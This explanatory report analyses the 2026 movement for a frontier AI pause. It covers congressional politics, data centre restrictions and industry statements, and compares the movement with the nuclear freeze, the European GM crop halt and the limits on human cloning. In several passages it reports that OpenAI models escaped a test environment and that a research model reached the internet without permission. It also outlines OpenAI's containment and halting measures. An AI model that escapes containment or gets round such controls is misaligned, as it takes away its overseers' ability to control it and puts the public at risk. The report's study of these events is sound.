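Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, argues that voters chose guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026), Irwin, Hashim and Ford warn that the new majority has little consensus on what those rules should be.

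Any such law would need some Republican votes. By WilmerHale's count, the Democrats had won 55 seats in the Senate and 256 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need five Republican senators to pass a bill that Trump was willing to sign. To override his veto they would need two-thirds of each house, including 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. A handful of Republicans might well vote for safety tests, but it is hard to see so many defying their own president to stop AI development.

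Data centre restrictions may slow AI sooner than any pause law. Hashim notes that the morning after the elections, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. Companies need those buildings to train larger models, though they could build elsewhere or use existing ones more efficiently. If the restrictions slow development, campaigners will have got part of what they want because of voters who were mostly worried about electricity and water. But the restrictions would disappear once a company offered to pay for its own power, even if no one had learned to control superintelligence.

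### What the companies have done

By September 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who all head leading AI companies, were publicly urging the government to oversee the technology more closely, which put them at odds with Trump. Amodei also wanted slower progress. According to da Rui and Fournes, Anthropic had said earlier that year that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier AI.

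These statements are closer to the campaigners' position than anything the companies said in March 2023, but they don't commit anyone to stopping or make the conditional promise that Stop the AI Race wants. A chief executive who asks Congress for rules can appear responsible while continuing to build until Congress acts. Casar told reporters that some people in the industry had also objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

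The companies' own employees may have had more influence than outside protesters. Many signed the summer's petition for a slowdown framework, and several endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Companies have reason to listen to skilled researchers, who are hard to replace. If campaigners' writing first worried some of those employees, it influenced the companies through their staff rather than through pressure from voters.

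On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Axios reported the announcement in an article on the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. About a month before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment.

The second stoppage, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers around them, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by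 staff, and another before release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

The eleven-day halt met the basic definition of a pause, since OpenAI stopped work until it had dealt with a specific problem. It also undercut the claim that a leading company can't stop even briefly without losing the race. But OpenAI acted alone, set its own conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them. PauseAI wants a treaty that would bind every developer and would not let training resume just because one company had repaired its containment.

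OpenAI gave a technical reason for the September pause, and that reason is enough to explain it. A company whose model has reached the internet without permission has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and its own staff, even without protests. Campaigners may have made the decision easier by getting people used to the idea that a laboratory could stop, or by preparing journalists and politicians to treat a model's escape as alarming.

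Better evidence may emerge in 2027. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to question developers about how they test and monitor their models, and to use subpoenas and document requests. If legislators ask OpenAI for records of its internal discussions from August and September, they could find out whether anyone mentioned protests, the employees' petition or the coming elections when the company was deciding to stop.

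## Did earlier movements win a halt to a technology?

Movements have sometimes helped to halt a technology, but mass support was neither sufficient nor necessary. In the early 1980s, most Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons and at least 750,000 people marched for one, but the United States never agreed to it. In Europe, much smaller protests helped to stop approvals of new genetically modified (GM) crops for about six years. Governments acted against human cloning within months, with hardly any public campaign. GM crops and human cloning were easier to halt mainly because the people and organisations with the power to refuse them lost little by doing so. Most of those who could halt frontier AI have more to lose.

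### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg urged American peace groups to demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Several of the groups wanted the United States to stop making them unilaterally, but Forsberg thought most Americans would support a halt that bound both sides. PauseAI insists on a treaty for much the same reason.

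The idea of a nuclear freeze spread quickly. On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people gathered in New York, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, though *Calling to Halt* puts the number at about 750,000. Ten states voted on the freeze that autumn, and nine approved it. In five polls from 1983, an average of 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it.

But this support depended on what the Soviet Union would do. In 1982, 72% of Americans supported a freeze on both sides' arsenals, but only 30% would have supported one that gave the Soviets an advantage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*. President Ronald Reagan also had a popular alternative, that both sides reduce their stockpiles. In a poll reported by the Los Angeles Times (1985), more than 80% supported reductions and almost as many supported a freeze.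 A politician could therefore oppose the freeze and still offer voters something they liked, as opponents of an AI pause can by proposing safety standards.

In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a nuclear freeze resolution with one that favoured arms reductions, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*. The House passed a freeze resolution the following May, by 278 to 149, but NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* called it non-binding and largely symbolic. A late amendment would end any freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time.

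Soon afterwards Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, as Maar points out in *A Force to be Reckoned With*. Legislators could please both freeze supporters and the Pentagon by voting for the freeze and then for the missile. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a freeze by 58 to 40 on 31 October 1983, according to Voteview. The television film *The Day After* reached nearly 100 million viewers three weeks later, too late to affect either vote.

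Reagan's officials formed a group from the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department that travelled the country arguing against the freeze. In March 1983 Reagan announced plans for a missile shield, which critics called "Star Wars". Maar thinks the plans took away much of the movement's momentum because they promised protection from nuclear war without a freeze. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election heavily.

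Historians disagree about whether the campaign contributed to later arms reductions. Wittner thinks it did. Reagan had opposed every earlier nuclear arms agreement, but in April 1982 he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In late 1983 he told his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue". Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, met Western campaigners and followed some of their advice. By the early 1990s both countries had reduced their arsenals and stopped nuclear testing.

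Griffith (2025), in a review of *Dreams for a Decade*, gives more credit to Reagan's own strategy. Reagan stationed hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe, which a freeze would have prevented. He then traded them away in a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. He first proposed this exchange in November 1981, seven months before the New York rally, so the American campaign is unlikely to have given him the idea. But European protesters may have influenced him. *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* finds that until the end of 1981 his administration seemed more concerned about protests in Europe than at home.

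In *Calling to Halt*, the historian Bradford Martin concludes that the campaign won no concrete policy but had more influence than popular accounts allow. The best evidence of success concerns a narrower demand. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, credits a parallel campaign against the MX missile with helping to cut the planned number from 200 to 50. Congress could make that cut by refusing funding, without needing Soviet agreement.

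The large reductions came only when the leaders of both countries wanted them, at least five years after the New York rally. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years may not have that long.

### European protests against GM crops

Europeans turned against GM food partly because of mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic modification. In March 1996, the month GM crops arrived in Europe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Officials had spent years insisting that beef was safe, so people had less reason to believe them about GM food. The Pew Charitable Trusts also link European wariness to this and other unrelated food scares.

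*Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks at the movement against genetically modified (GM) food to assess whether protests could bring about an AI pause. Its author, who had taken part in AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours on the GM literature and surveyed six historians. The study reports that between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. In the same period, media coverage became more hostile, and campaigners began protesting more often and in more ways.

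National governments and supermarkets then acted on the public's worries. From 1997, some governments banned GM products that the European Union had already approved. Friends of the Earth and other groups pressured supermarkets with leaflets and media campaigns. The British chain Iceland gave up GM ingredients in March 1998, and other big European supermarkets followed by spring 1999.

At a meeting in June 1999, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals of GM products until the EU had stricter rules, according to the American Society of International Law's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes among EU ministers, and 26 were enough to prevent a decision. No new GM product could be sold in the EU without approval, so they could keep new products off the market without passing a law.

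The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have approved products itself when ministers were deadlocked. It finally did so in May 2004, for a type of sweetcorn, according to The Scientist's *Euro GM moratorium ends*. That was the first new approval since mid-1998, so *Go Mobilize* wrongly dates the end of the halt to 2002.

Academic histories broadly support the rest of the study's account, but they give retailers a larger role. *Go Mobilize* says supermarkets reinforced a trend that national bans had already started. In *Introduction*, Murphy and Levidow write that protests led retailers to drop GM ingredients, and that politicians then imposed the halt to regain control. Schurman argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the industry's structure was a primary reason the movement succeeded.

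The dates support *Go Mobilize* on how the restrictions began, but shops probably did more to make them last. A company gains little from legal permission to sell food that supermarkets will not stock. In 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. Lieberman and Zito report in *Contested frames* that GM foods were still hard to find in European shops four years later.

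Refusing GM food cost supermarkets little because they could buy ordinary soya and maize instead. Their customers hardly noticed, since GM ingredients had made food only slightly cheaper. Many of those who lost money were American exporters, who had no votes in Europe. American industry groups put their losses at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*.

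Winning a halt doesn't show that the halt was a good idea. The Pew Charitable Trusts note that scientists generally agreed the products were safe. IRGC, a body that studies how societies manage risk, argues in a case study that looks at the dispute from the companies' side that Europe lost jobs and opportunities and gained nothing in return (IRGC, 2018).

The halt was also hard to lift. Politicians had said it would stay until new rules restored public confidence. But when the European Parliament voted for stricter rules, France and five other countries still wanted to keep it, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. An AI pause might likewise continue after the conditions its supporters set for ending it were met.

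The halt on GM crops never went beyond Europe. In 2018, European farmers grew about 0.1 million hectares of them, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. The regional halt still helped Europeans who didn't want to eat GM food, but a regional halt on AI would do much less for someone who fears that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

### Limits on human cloning

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The next month, President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. In June, the leaders of eight large countries agreed that no one should be allowed to use the technique to create a child. In November, UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific organisation, adopted a declaration against cloning people, according to the Center for Public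 Integrity.

Many scientists themselves wanted limits on human cloning. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep, said there were many reasons never to copy a person. The Center for Genetics and Society lists 40 Nobel laureates and several medical associations among the opponents of human cloning. In 2001 the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, asked for an international moratorium, as Mayor reports in *Royal Society calls for moratorium on human reproductive cloning*. Politicians who restricted human cloning therefore faced little opposition from the experts best able to clone a person.

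Those experts gave up very little. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying this with people would have exposed women and babies to terrible risks for no urgent medical purpose. Scientists cared more about cloning embryos to research new treatments, and they tried to protect that work. When 63 science academies asked the United Nations to ban cloning babies, they insisted that cloning for stem cells stay legal (Lorenzi, *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*).

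The agreement broke down over that research. Some governments wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for any purpose, and others refused. After four years of debate, the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against all human cloning in March 2005, with 34 countries opposed and 37 abstaining. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* describes the declaration as mostly of little consequence.

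Nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a baby. National laws, the physical danger and the lack of demand were enough to deter human cloning without a treaty. They are unlikely to be enough for frontier AI, because many people want it and companies spend huge sums to build it.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

| | Nuclear freeze | GM crops in Europe | Human cloning | Frontier AI |
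|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event that drew attention | Reagan's arms build-up and talk of winning a nuclear war | Mad cow disease and the first GM imports | Dolly the sheep | Escaped models and employees' warnings |
| Who could refuse cheaply | Congress, for single weapons | Supermarkets and national governments | Scientists and governments | Towns, for data centres |
| Who would lose most | The military and arms makers | Seed companies and American exporters | Almost nobody | AI companies and their investors |
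| Rivalry between states | Decisive | A trade dispute | Slight | Strong |
| Result | No freeze, but later reductions | No new approvals for about six years | Many national limits, no binding global treaty | No government pause so far |

Frontier AI has now had triggering events. In 2023, *Go Mobilize* found none, and noted that even ChatGPT had not led to widespread protest. Since then, OpenAI's models have escaped a test environment, and members of Congress proposed an AI kill switch within days of the news. But an alarming event has the most effect when somebody can act on it immediately, as European supermarkets could.

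AI has no real equivalent of those supermarkets. *Go Mobilize* explains why a boycott would probably fail. AI companies were already losing money on their current products in the hope of building something far more valuable, so losing customers would not necessarily stop them. They also gave many models away, and people used AI for too many things to avoid it easily. Towns that refuse data centres come closest, because they can avoid higher electricity bills while giving up few permanent jobs, but a company can often build in another town.

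Campaigners against GM crops also had the advantage that new products needed approval, so they could win by preventing a decision. American and European companies don't need approval to train a new model, so supporters of an AI pause have to get a law or treaty passed, which opponents can block at many points. Pause supporters therefore have a reason to back some safety standards. If Congress required approval for the most powerful models, a later government could pause development by refusing to grant it.

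Most people would lose little from a pause at first, because they could keep using existing AI. AI companies and their investors would lose a great deal, and they have the money to resist. *Go Mobilize* judged in 2023 that AI companies probably lobbied no more heavily than the biotechnology industry, which spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Biotechnology is now a poor guide to how strong the opposition could become, since Leading the Future alone started with more than $100 million for American elections. Money doesn't guarantee victory, as the AI industry found in November 2026, but a commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* warned that AI companies might spend tens of billions, and compared AI to the railways.

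AI is most like nuclear weapons because states compete over both, but in one way the problem is harder with AI. Supporters of the nuclear freeze could say that it would keep two roughly equal sides equal. Trump says the United States is far ahead of China in AI. If he is right, a pause would require the United States to stop extending its lead and China to accept being behind, so each government could think the deal favoured the other. The nuclear case also gives some hope, since the United States and the Soviet Union made large cuts to their nuclear arsenals once both leaders wanted them, only a few years after a freeze had seemed impossible.

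AI researchers are also more divided than biologists were about cloning babies. Like the scientists' position on cloning, the Statement on Superintelligence would ban the most frightening use of a technology and leave useful ones legal. But biologists could easily define what they were giving up, because a doctor either places a cloned embryo in a womb or does not. Nobody can say exactly which training run would produce a superintelligence, and building one is the main ambition of several leading companies.

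### Three cases cannot give a success rate

These three cases can't reliably show how often campaigns for a halt succeed. Counting GM crops and cloning as wins and the freeze as a loss gives a success rate of two in three, but even if a researcher had picked the cases at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 99%. The cases are also not a random sample, because people remember GM crops and cloning partly because something stopped, and few remember campaigns that achieved nothing.

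The count also depends on the definition of success. The nuclear freeze campaign had failed as of 1984 but looks more successful as of 1992, if it deserves credit for what happened in between. The anti-GM movement won in Europe but lost in the United States, where companies were selling the same technology. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* attributes even the European result to "peculiar circumstances" and calls it a rare achievement in EU policymaking.

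It is unclear which earlier movements belong in the comparison. charlieh943, who wrote *Go Mobilize*, later suggested that the scientists who built the atomic bomb and then warned about it might be a closer comparison than GM protesters, because many AI researchers are also protesting. The study used GM crops partly because neither they nor AI had produced a clear warning of large-scale harm. After the incidents of 2026, the campaigns that followed nuclear accidents may be a better match.

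To estimate a success rate, a researcher would need to list every organised campaign to halt a technology over some long period, including those that quickly disappeared. They would also need to decide in advance what counted as a halt, where it had to apply and how soon it had to come. For AI, a strict test would require a halt in every country able to build the most powerful systems. Neither the nuclear freeze campaign nor the European GM movement achieved a comparable halt within five years.
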